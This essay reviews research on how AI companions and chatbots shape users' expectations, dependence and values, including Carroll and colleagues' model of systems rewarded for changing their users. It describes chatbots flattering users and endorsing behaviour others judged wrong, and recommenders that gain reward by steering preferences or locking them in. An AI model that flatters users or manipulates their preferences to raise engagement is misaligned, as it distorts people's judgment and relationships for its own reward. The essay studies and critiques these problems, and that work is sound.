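Someone may choose AI more often because they have learned that it is better at comforting people than they thought. This only corrects an expectation about chatbots. Another person's standard for good support may also have changed. If he gets used to instant replies, constant agreement and never having to ask how the other person is, he may come to expect more of people. A phone call with a friend who is as kind as ever might then satisfy him less than it used to.

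There is good evidence that people learned from talking to the AI. In Studies 2 and 3, they rated its emotional support about one point higher afterwards, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human ended up rating the AI about as highly as those who chose AI had expected to. But people re-rated only the partner they had talked to, so the studies can't show whether talking to AI lowered anyone's opinion of humans. Study 4 provides a hint that learning isn't the only cause of the change. People who had only learned that AI was helpful could have ticked both AI and humans, yet the share of the personal group ticking a human fell by 10 percentage points. Some of them may have ticked only their favourite, however.

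*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at what people expect of others. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering chatbot that supported their views or a neutral one. They then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. People who had used the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

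In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others had none. People with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family.

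People in the trial who talked to a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people who talked to a neutral one, even though their social lives hadn't shrunk. This could happen if they had come to expect more from other people. But then they should also have felt less understood by those around them, and the trial found no significant difference in this. The difference in satisfaction was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. It is also possible that the neutral conversations made ordinary company seem a little better. The evidence that people's standards changed is therefore weaker than the evidence for learning, and it concerns chatbots that flatter.

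People's standards can change without their values changing. Someone who now finds friends slow to understand may care about friendship as much as before. None of these studies measured how people weigh being understood against qualities such as loyalty or honesty, which might show whether their values have changed.

### Wanting more while enjoying it less

Kirk and colleagues found signs that learning how good AI is does not explain why people choose it again. If it did, they should go on enjoying it. The researchers made five versions of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, using a steering vector, a mathematical adjustment to a model's internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal ones to ones that joked, expressed emotion and showed interest in the user as a friend would. The study's 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for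 four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and their intention to seek AI company in future was almost 6 points stronger. Personal conversations also raised that intention more than political ones, which fits Study 4. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing.

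Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that their sadness at parting from the AI rose over the month while their enjoyment fell. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one would lead one more of them to show this pattern. "Dependency" is too strong a word for this evidence, because small changes in the ratings were enough to qualify and most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Many people would feel a little sad at that point even if they had had enough of the AI.

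Other evidence suggests that serious dependence is less common than ordinary reliance. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analysed transcripts of people talking to AI companions. People often sought comfort from the AI, but only 2.8% of transcripts showed distress about the bond itself, and only 6.9% included claims that the AI alone could meet the person's needs. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots but that the studies do not show true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

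### Flattery after a quarrel

Comfort easily turns into taking the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They selected only posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, yet the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* (Dolan, 2026) describes separate research in which models trained to be warm became more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. Their error rates rose most when users expressed vulnerability, which is when people are likely to want comfort.

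Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. People whose actions it endorsed felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, half of those the chatbot had endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those it had criticised.

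The experiments had no neutral group, so some of this difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral comparison in another experiment, with 1,099 people. One conversation with the flattering chatbot about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different things, so both could be right. The missing apologies in the 800 real conflicts also may not all have been losses, because nobody knew who had been at fault. In Cheng and colleagues' other experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong, and flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by more than a point.

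People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. The paper's evidence that flattery promotes dependence consists of these stated intentions, collected after a single exchange. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They chose it mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, though they didn't find its advice more useful.

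### The case for AI support

AI is available when other people aren't. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a 2026 interview study of young adults with AI partners, participants already in treatment used their companions for support between therapy sessions, and one said hers had helped her keep taking her medication. Most thought the relationship had been good for them, but approving of a change afterward doesn't necessarily make it acceptable.

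Many people also find it easier to be open with a listener who won't think less of them. In Shi and colleagues' studies, the more people expected AI to be less judgmental than a stranger, the more likely they were to choose it. Only their beliefs about emotional support predicted the choice more strongly. The seven students Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed for *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* likewise valued AI as a place to talk without being judged. AI may also help people practise for harder conversations. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises earlier research in which users described chances to rehearse social interactions, although that research also found an increase in several kinds of distressed expression among companion users.

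Results conflict on whether talking to an AI relieves loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube did. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, though the chatbot improved mood more than the journal did. The paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have helped them.

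Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people such as some elderly adults. This is probably the strongest argument for AI support, because someone with nobody to call may otherwise have no support at all. The evidence is discouraging but weak. *你会和AI掏心掏肺吗* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a survey by Stanford researchers of 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI. Among people with few close friends or relatives, those who used it heavily reported lower wellbeing, but this may be because unhappy people use it more. A fair test would offer a companion to randomly chosen isolated people and compare them with others who got nothing.

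### The case against it

Conversations with AI could replace those that teach people to deal with each other. Myra Cheng, who led the flattery study, worries that people's social skills will suffer. She told Stanford (2026) that "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people." Lin and Hou's students who tended to keep their distance from others used AI to avoid being vulnerable with people. Chatbots also give people little practice in comforting others. In the UBC trial, the AI expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy.

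None of these studies measured social skills before and after, so the loss of practice remains a hypothesis. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reduction over three weeks in the time people spent with others. Longer studies have found links between chatbot use and loneliness. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn and Dunnigan Folk surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use and loneliness had a reciprocal relationship, but he avoided calling it a spiral because other changes in people's lives could explain both.

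Ibrahim and colleagues' experimental results on effort and satisfaction give some support to the idea that people will become less tolerant of friction with other people, though the effects were small. A stronger version might resemble the view of one participant interviewed in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, who considered relationships with AI "way better than those with human beings" because AI is nearly always positive. Someone who feels this way may have had unkind partners and be right to want better. But if constant approval becomes the standard, even a kind partner who sometimes disagrees will fall short.

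The best evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from a trial that took AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and they saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Most participants had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, and without it they asked other people for help. Some of the contact that AI had displaced seems to have been these small requests rather than heart-to-heart talks.

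The reduction in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after people resumed using AI. By contrast, switching off the ranked feed on X had no detectable effect on opinions. People may return to old friends and colleagues more easily than to old opinions, at least after a year or two of using ChatGPT. But Zhao and colleagues studied loneliness and social contact, so it is still unknown whether someone who has come to prefer confiding in AI would lose that preference after a break.

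## Why a system may be rewarded for changing its users

Someone who comes to prefer confiding in a chatbot will probably use it more often. If the company trains the chatbot to maximise use, the training rewards whatever changed that preference, even if nobody at the company wanted the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. When a person's views change, a designer has to decide which of those views the system should serve. The paper compares eight rules for deciding and finds that each either rewards unwanted influence or can be so cautious that the system does almost nothing.

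### A model in which the person can change

Many recommenders and chatbots learn partly by reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as it can over time. A reward function scores each thing the system might do. Standard methods keep this function fixed throughout training. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the scores depend on the user's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

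The model is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩. It adds Θ, the set of possible states of mind, to a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. The table illustrates each part with the paper's main example, in which a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Bob's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
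| S | The possible states of the outside world | Only one, because nothing outside Bob matters here |
| Θ | The person's possible states of mind, each written θ | Ordinary or converted |
| A | The actions open to the system | Push a conspiracy video or do nothing |
| T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a) | The chance of each next state of the world and of the mind, given the present ones and the action | A push makes Bob a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self |
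| Rθ(s, a, s′) | The score that the person, in state of mind θ, gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′ | Ordinary Bob and converted Bob give different scores to the same push |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In symbols, no policy maximises the expected value of the total score over all steps t, Σ Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for every θ in Θ. If every version of Bob agreed on the best policy, the system could follow it.

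A change in θ can be a change in values, beliefs, emotions or tiredness, because θ includes anything in the person that affects their scores. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would find if applied to that person at that moment. They doubt that any technique will reliably separate preferences from moods and mistakes.

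### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Each version of Bob scores the system's two actions as follows.

| | System pushes a video | System does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Before Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, he wouldn't want the videos even if he later became one, but once converted, he would want them even if he stopped being one. No policy satisfies both sets of preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

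Recommenders usually score each recommendation by how the user responds at the time, for example by clicking. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. The system maximises Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t. Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the system plans three steps ahead. The first push scores −100 because ordinary Bob hates it. The next two score 100 each because Bob has been converted by then. Pushing therefore scores 100 in total, while doing nothing scores 30.

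Over n steps, pushing earns 100n − 200 and doing nothing earns 10n, so pushing earns more from the third step onwards. If Bob objected more strongly, and the first push earned −1,000 instead of −100, pushing would still earn more over 13 steps or more. The system doesn't need a goal about Bob's beliefs to favour pushing, because it maximises total reward and his beliefs affect that total.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for permanent changes in a person. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing the person.

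A defender of real-time reward could argue that, if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This assumes that scores from different moments can be added together, and that 100 points from converted Bob are worth the same as 100 from ordinary Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Letting ordinary Bob raise the score of his objection until it outweighed everything that followed would not help, because converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and this could continue indefinitely.

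### Planning less far ahead

With these numbers, a system that plans only one or two steps ahead will leave ordinary Bob alone. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes many steps to work. Some researchers have therefore suggested limiting how far ahead systems plan.

But short-sighted systems have problems too. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gets a higher score than ordinary news today but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait scores worse over time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A short-sighted system also wouldn't help Bob once he was converted, because another push would then add 100 to its reward and doing nothing would subtract 100.

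### Which of the person's views should count

Somebody has to decide which of Bob's views counts, even if an engineer treats his state of mind as one more fact about the world so that a single reward function covers everything. The most obvious such function scores each step by Bob's view at that step, which is real-time reward again. The table lists the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compared.

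| Rule | Whose view counts | Ordinary Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's view at each step | Pushed | Rewards changes that raise later scores |
| Final reward | The person's view at the end, applied to every step | Pushed | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's view at the start | Left alone | Can lock in the starting view |
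| Natural shifts reward | The views the person would have had without the system | Left alone | Gives up on helping people to improve on those views, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The view at each step, using only policies that leave the natural course of the person's views unchanged | Left alone | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The view at each step, with no planning ahead | Left alone | Permits clickbait and makes systems less capable |
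| Privileged reward | One view that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to have | Left alone | Often allows only doing nothing |

For Bob, final reward is worse than real-time reward, though it sounds sensible because people often judge an experience better in hindsight. Three pushes turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who then gives each push 100 points, including the one he hated at the time. The total is 300, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Pushing scores higher even if there is only one step, because the push changes Bob before he judges it.

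Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule. People compare answers after reading them, so a model can get a better rating by winning them over, whether it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves out awkward facts. They also think that training recommenders by reinforcement learning resembles real-time reward. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, and a real product may combine several kinds of training.

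ParetoUD (Pareto unambiguous desirability), which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, is the most protective rule. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among qualifying policies, the system must pick one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Over three steps, ordinary Bob gives doing nothing 30 points and a plan with one push −80. More pushes lower his score further, so only doing nothing qualifies.

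The same was true in four of the paper's five examples, if showing ordinary news counts as doing nothing. In the fifth, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Under ParetoUD, the system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so he drinks two. Carroll and colleagues list this outcome as hard to assess, so even a rule that every version of a person accepts can recommend a questionable method.

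### How a system can lock in a person's starting view

Scoring everything by Bob's initial view solves the original problem if he starts as his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives three pushes −300 points and doing nothing 30, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the company measured his preferences, he would give three pushes 300 points and doing nothing −300. Left alone, he would return to his ordinary self after one step, so the system keeps pushing to prevent this. If he recovered anyway and asked it to stop, it would ignore him and convert him again.

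Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It can happen whenever a system keeps serving an old preference, even without malice or false measurement. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would then encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Measuring his preferences again later wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept him in the same state of mind, he may repeat what he said before.

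Initial reward doesn't always keep people as they are, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hasn't pursued it and would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though he scores every step of his new life at −10.

*Constructive Alignment* and other recent work treat changing preferences as something an assistant should track. A model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* shows that an assistant that does so can still slow changes in its user's values. The assistant keeps a record M of the user's values V. At each step, it moves the record by λ(V − M), part of the way towards the user's current values, while its influence moves those values by α(M − V), back towards the record.

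Suppose a user whose values sat at 0 on some scale thinks hard and moves to 10, while the assistant's record of those values is still at 0. At each step, the record moves a tenth of the way toward the user (λ = 0.1), and the user moves a fifth of the way toward the record (α = 0.2). After one step, the user is back at 8 and the record is at 1. With no other influences, the two eventually meet at 3.3, so the user keeps only a third of the change. In general, the user keeps a share λ/(λ + α). If the assistant learned faster, with λ at 0.8, the user would keep four-fifths. The full model also includes friends, experience and chance, any of which could change the user's values again.

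Users in this model may not notice the problem, because they use the assistant more when its record is close to their values. An assistant that has pulled someone's values back towards its record will seem to understand that person well.

### The same numbers with a different story

Most people would say the system should leave ordinary Bob alone, whatever his converted self would think. But Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she scores it at 100, even for the times when she was tired.

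Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though it might be right to respect her wish for peace. If the right answers for Bob and Diana differ, a rule based only on the numbers cannot get both right. It would also need facts that the model leaves out, such as whether the person had earlier asked for help or whether the influence works by deceiving them. Designers could add such facts or write a separate rule for each case, but that is harder for a social media feed or a general chatbot, which might influence somebody's politics, hobbies and diet.

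### Limits on how far a system may move people

Designers could also leave the choice of rule open and limit how much the system changes people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed doing this before a company releases a new recommender. They trained a model on records of what an existing recommender had shown people and what those people had picked, then used it to predict how the same people's preferences would develop under the new recommender.

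They compared the predicted preferences with a baseline they considered reasonably safe. Their main candidate for this baseline was how preferences would change if the recommender showed items at random. For each item a person would pick under the new recommender, they calculated how much more the person would value it than in the baseline, then added up the differences. If someone values a video at 8 but would otherwise have valued it at 3, the video adds 5 to the total. The system can then lose reward in proportion to this total.

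In a simulation, a recommender trained to plan ahead drove people's preferences towards a single spot. It did 35% worse on this kind of measure than a short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still got people to engage with its recommendations. But the simulated people's preferences changed according to a model from earlier research, so the results show that the method can work, not how real users change. The measure also covers only the items people pick. If a feed stopped showing someone news and they lost interest in it, the measure might not capture that loss.

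Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose fixed limits instead of a penalty. Let Δ(t) be the distance, at time t, between the preferences we would expect a person to have with the system and those expected under some baseline. They limit the total over the whole period to a budget B, so that Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and each step to a maximum δ, so that Δ(t) ≤ δ.

Suppose B is 10, δ is 2 and each step is a week. The system may move someone by 2 for five weeks, or by 1 for ten. A change of 0.1 that lasted 100 weeks would also use up the budget. A small lasting change can thus count the same as a large brief one, although a person might care much more about one than the other.

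Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum for each step as a limit on speed, but their formula limits the size of the gap. In the example, the gap could jump from 0 to 2 overnight without exceeding the limit. To limit speed, they would need to restrict how much the gap can grow from one week to the next. Their use of expected preferences creates another loophole. If a feed were equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes, the person's expected preferences would not change and Δ(t) would be zero. They sketch the proposal without testing it, and leave open how to measure distance and where to set the limits.

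*Co-Alignment* includes tests, but with a simulated human. The simulated human could see all of an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles, while the AI could see only the squares around it. The two had to learn to communicate so that the AI could reach a goal. Training penalised either partner for moving further from its starting behaviour than its limit allowed. Pairs reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts when both partners adapted, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted.

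Looser budgets worked better than tight ones, which suggests that limiting adaptation hurts performance. But the evidence is weak, because even the best variant in that set of comparisons succeeded only 15.6% of the time. The longest attempts lasted 80 steps, too short to show what happens to partners who adapt to each other over months.

### What to compare the change with

All of these limits need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a system passes. *Co-Alignment* uses the person's starting point. If Bob is already converted at that point, his recovery counts as drift, and keeping him converted does not. If the baseline is instead how Bob would develop without the system, he is expected to recover, so keeping him converted counts as influence.

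"Without the system" is also hard to define. A feed of random items is still a feed, and on a site full of conspiracy videos it would show Bob some of them. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a search engine, a friend or no conversation at all. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They add that a baseline of no intervention can guard against manipulation but suits addiction badly, since a person's preferences may already be on a harmful course. (Choosing a baseline is a moral question as well as a technical one.)

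Even with a clear definition, nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. An experiment with a control group estimates the average difference between groups, but a limit that protects each individual has to rely on a prediction of how that person would have developed without the system. Errors in that prediction will look like influence or hide it.

### From an incentive to evidence about real systems

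The model shows which strategy would earn a system the most reward, but a deployed system may never have found that strategy in training, or may be unable to carry it out. To establish that a real system acts on the incentive, researchers would need to show that it changed people, that the change earned it more reward, and that training strengthened the behaviour because of that extra reward.

Good evidence shows that AI can change people. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulated users' preferences in practice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites two later studies of persuasion. In a 2025 study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information. In a 2024 study, brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the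 effect lasted at least two months. But researchers had set these systems up to persuade, so the studies don't show that a system learned to persuade people because it was rewarded for doing so.

Other findings are closer to evidence of this incentive. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots strengthened people's intention to seek AI company. A company that earns more when people return would profit from that change. However, the researchers built the friendly manner into the model, so it didn't arise from training on how people used it. The experiment on X found that ranking changed some opinions, but it didn't show that X's software was rewarded for changing them.

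Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite flattering chatbots and clickbait as behaviour that fits the model. Both do fit, but a simpler explanation is that many people already like agreement and sensational headlines, so a system can earn reward by supplying them without changing anyone's tastes. The sleep reminders on the Chinese video app are similarly ambiguous, since they may mainly have revealed tastes users already had.

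Bob's case suggests a better test. The first push earns 110 points less than doing nothing, so a system that only served his present tastes would never make that push. Researchers with access to a platform could look for recommendations that reliably lower engagement at first and raise it later. That alone wouldn't be proof, because recommenders also try out unpopular items to learn what people like. The researchers could therefore randomly assign users to two versions that experiment equally often, one that plans far ahead and one that plans only one step ahead, and measure people's preferences away from the platform. If only the far-planning version lowered engagement at first and moved people towards whatever it could most easily supply, that would be strong evidence that it was acting on the incentive.

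## Judging a change of values by how it came about

Most people would protect Bob from the conspiracy videos but let the trainer nudge Diana to exercise, although the two cases have the same numbers. An obvious explanation is that exercise is good for Diana and conspiracy theories are false. This explanation relies on a standard outside the person, such as health or truth. Such a standard is harder to find when someone has come to care more about success and less about tradition, because people disagree about which should matter more. Several philosophers and alignment researchers therefore judge a change of values by how it came about.

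*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what an AI system should learn from people whose moral judgments change over time. If people changed their answers because they thought the matter through, the system should presumably give the later answers more weight. If the answers merely fluctuate, the system needs a method that tolerates noise, and it should perhaps ignore some changes altogether. Designers need to know what caused the change to choose between these methods.

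### Why the new values can't settle the question

Suppose a woman takes a job in another city and, five years later, ranks achievement above time with her family. By her old ranking she has lost something important, and by her new one she has gained. Neither judgment is neutral, because each relies on one of the rankings in dispute. If we ask her today, she will judge by her new ranking.

In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire, of a modern kind that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all done it, and they tell you it is fabulous. But they would say so whether becoming a vampire was good for them or merely made them like being vampires.

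Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, makes a related argument about having a child. In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the act with the highest total. Someone who decides by imagining what parenthood would be like has to assign a value to that experience. Paul argues that they can't, because they have never had a similar experience, just as someone raised in a black-and-white room can't know what it is like to see red. Paul also notes that having a child may replace a person's core preferences, making them value a life they would have disliked before.

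Prospective parents could rely on surveys of other parents instead, but Paul replies that they would then have to ignore their own feelings about children, and most people don't think they should decide that way. Other philosophers are less pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports the argument that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood. It also describes a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, so you could rationally look too without knowing what is inside. This is a good reply to Paul's claim about ignorance, but it assumes that looking doesn't change what people enjoy. If it did, their enjoyment would be much weaker evidence, like the vampires' advice.

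Using a chatbot rarely involves one big decision of this kind, since people can try it for an evening and stop. But according to the encyclopedia, love can change people through individually trivial steps, such as a smile, a coffee and then a dinner. Decades later, they are living in a way they couldn't have imagined at the start. A year of confiding in a chatbot might have a similar effect, though nobody has shown that it does. If it does, there would be no single moment when the user could have weighed the old life against the new one.

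### Learning to value something new

In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2017) argues that a real change of values can be a person's own doing even if their old values can't justify the new ones. She distinguishes two ways in which people change themselves.

In self-cultivation, people change to serve values they already have. Callard gave up vegetarianism because refusing her Hungarian relatives' food made her a bad guest. She already cared about hospitality, so she could see in advance what she would gain.

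In aspiration, people try to acquire a value that they don't yet have. Callard's example is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night and buys a subscription to the symphony. He suspects that there is something worth hearing and is working to hear it, rather than trying to relax or seem sophisticated. *Proleptic Reasons* calls the kind of reason Bill acts on "proleptic". Someone has a proleptic reason when they know that their appreciation of a value is defective and want to improve it. Some philosophers accept that people aspire in this way but doubt that it takes a special kind of reason.

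For Callard, a change is a person's own work if they make it because they see a reason to be changed in that way. Someone who stops eating meat because the shops run out of it has changed, but not for such a reason. Her main example of aspiration is a college education. Treating students as customers assumes that they already know what they want, and treating them as children assumes that their teachers know it for them. Callard accepts treating students as children in elementary school, but she thinks college students need help and must still judge for themselves what is worth caring about. She recalls a teacher who would listen to her answer, stare at her and ask for another sentence.

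A chatbot might help people in the same way, and its influence on their values could then be large and acceptable. But aspirants are easy to mislead because, as Callard says, they have only a weak grasp of the value they are pursuing and depend on mentors to tell them whether they are getting it right. A bad teacher, or one paid by a record company, could have misled Bill.

### Three people who come to love jazz

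Nora Ammann proposes a test for such cases in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts. She argues there, and in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedure, so an election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins.

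Ammann asks how much the person determined the process of change, and to what extent they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In all three of her examples the person ends up loving jazz, so any difference between the cases must lie in the process.

| Person | How the love of jazz came about | Power to correct course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel | He is bored at a concert with a friend who loves jazz, suspects that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening attentively until he loves it too | He could have given up at any point |
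| Elsa | She joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it | The cult deliberately undermines it |
| Finley | They have no particular view of jazz until a recommender shows them many videos about its joys, and within weeks they are obsessed | They can stop watching, but the platform may encourage compulsive use |

Daniel's change is legitimate, and he is an aspirant in Callard's sense. Elsa's change is not legitimate, even if she chose to attend the first few meetings. Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Ammann gives three reasons for doubt: Finley had no sense beforehand that jazz was worth pursuing, the recommender probably serves to raise the company's income more than to broaden Finley's horizons, and such platforms can exploit weaknesses in human psychology.

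The missing inkling can't count for much, because plenty of people love a kind of music only because the radio happened to be on. It matters more whether Finley could notice the change and steer it, which depends on details the story leaves out. If the feed kept offering other music, explained why it was recommending jazz, and stopped recommending it when Finley skipped a few videos, it was much like a good radio station. If the feed instead dropped everything else because jazz kept Finley watching, Finley could still leave but would have had little reason to think of it.

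Experiments on other systems suggest that being able to opt out is not enough. Turning off X's ranked feed had no detectable effect on users' opinions, and biased autocomplete influenced writers even though they could have rejected every suggestion. Being able to reverse a change in one's views is of little use to people who don't know it has happened. Ammann herself says that self-determination doesn't settle every case, and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

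### Commitments without an exit

One reader replied to Ammann that some changes of values might be like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person could reasonably commit to such a change with no way to back out, provided that they approve of it now and would still approve if they knew more. For example, someone who wants to care less about online arguments might ask an app to block such arguments for a month and to refuse any request to lift the block early.

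Ammann sees the appeal of this argument, but she doubts that each person has a single better-informed future self, or that anyone could know what that self would accept. She admits that her test will sometimes forbid good changes. It would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, because nobody could back out. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse. For the blocking app, at least, a compromise seems possible. If the user knows beforehand that there is no exit, and the commitment covers one purpose for a limited time, the decision to enter can largely take the place of an exit.

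Another reader raised the case of antidepressants, which can change what people care about. Few would call this illegitimate, perhaps because patients take them voluntarily, but a patient may agree without knowing about a rare side effect. The same reader imagined people being paid a million dollars for each pill they take that makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept. If the effects add up, someone who freely takes a hundred pills one at a time becomes a murderer, though hardly anyone would have agreed to take all hundred at once.

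The pill is the most troubling of these cases for gradual adaptation, because the person passes Ammann's test at every step. Someone who lets a chatbot handle one more kind of personal message each month also chooses freely every time. To notice the overall change, they would have to compare their habits now with those they started with, rather than with last month's. They could do this by writing down at the start which messages they always want to write themselves.

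A good test, however, can't condemn every influence that people fail to notice. According to the reader who imagined the pill, people who join a new group at first only pretend to share its values, and later come to hold them. They often neither choose nor notice this change, and hardly anyone objects to it.

### Sour grapes and deliberate self-shaping

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster made a similar distinction. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference, one that forms when a person's wants shrink to fit the available options. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own wants. In a preface to a later edition, the philosopher Richard Holton gives the example of Stoics and Buddhists who knowingly train themselves to want only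 what they can have, whereas the fox's preference changes without his noticing.

Elster didn't think people could redesign themselves at will. He wrote that there is "hubris in the view that one can be the master of one's soul". Some states can't be reached by aiming at them. For example, trying to fall asleep can keep an insomniac awake.

If the only aim is to satisfy people's wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. By the same reasoning, a company could remove a useful feature, wait until its customers stopped missing it, and point to their recovered satisfaction scores. In the extreme case Holton describes, people's preferences adapt without limit, so anything we do will satisfy them.

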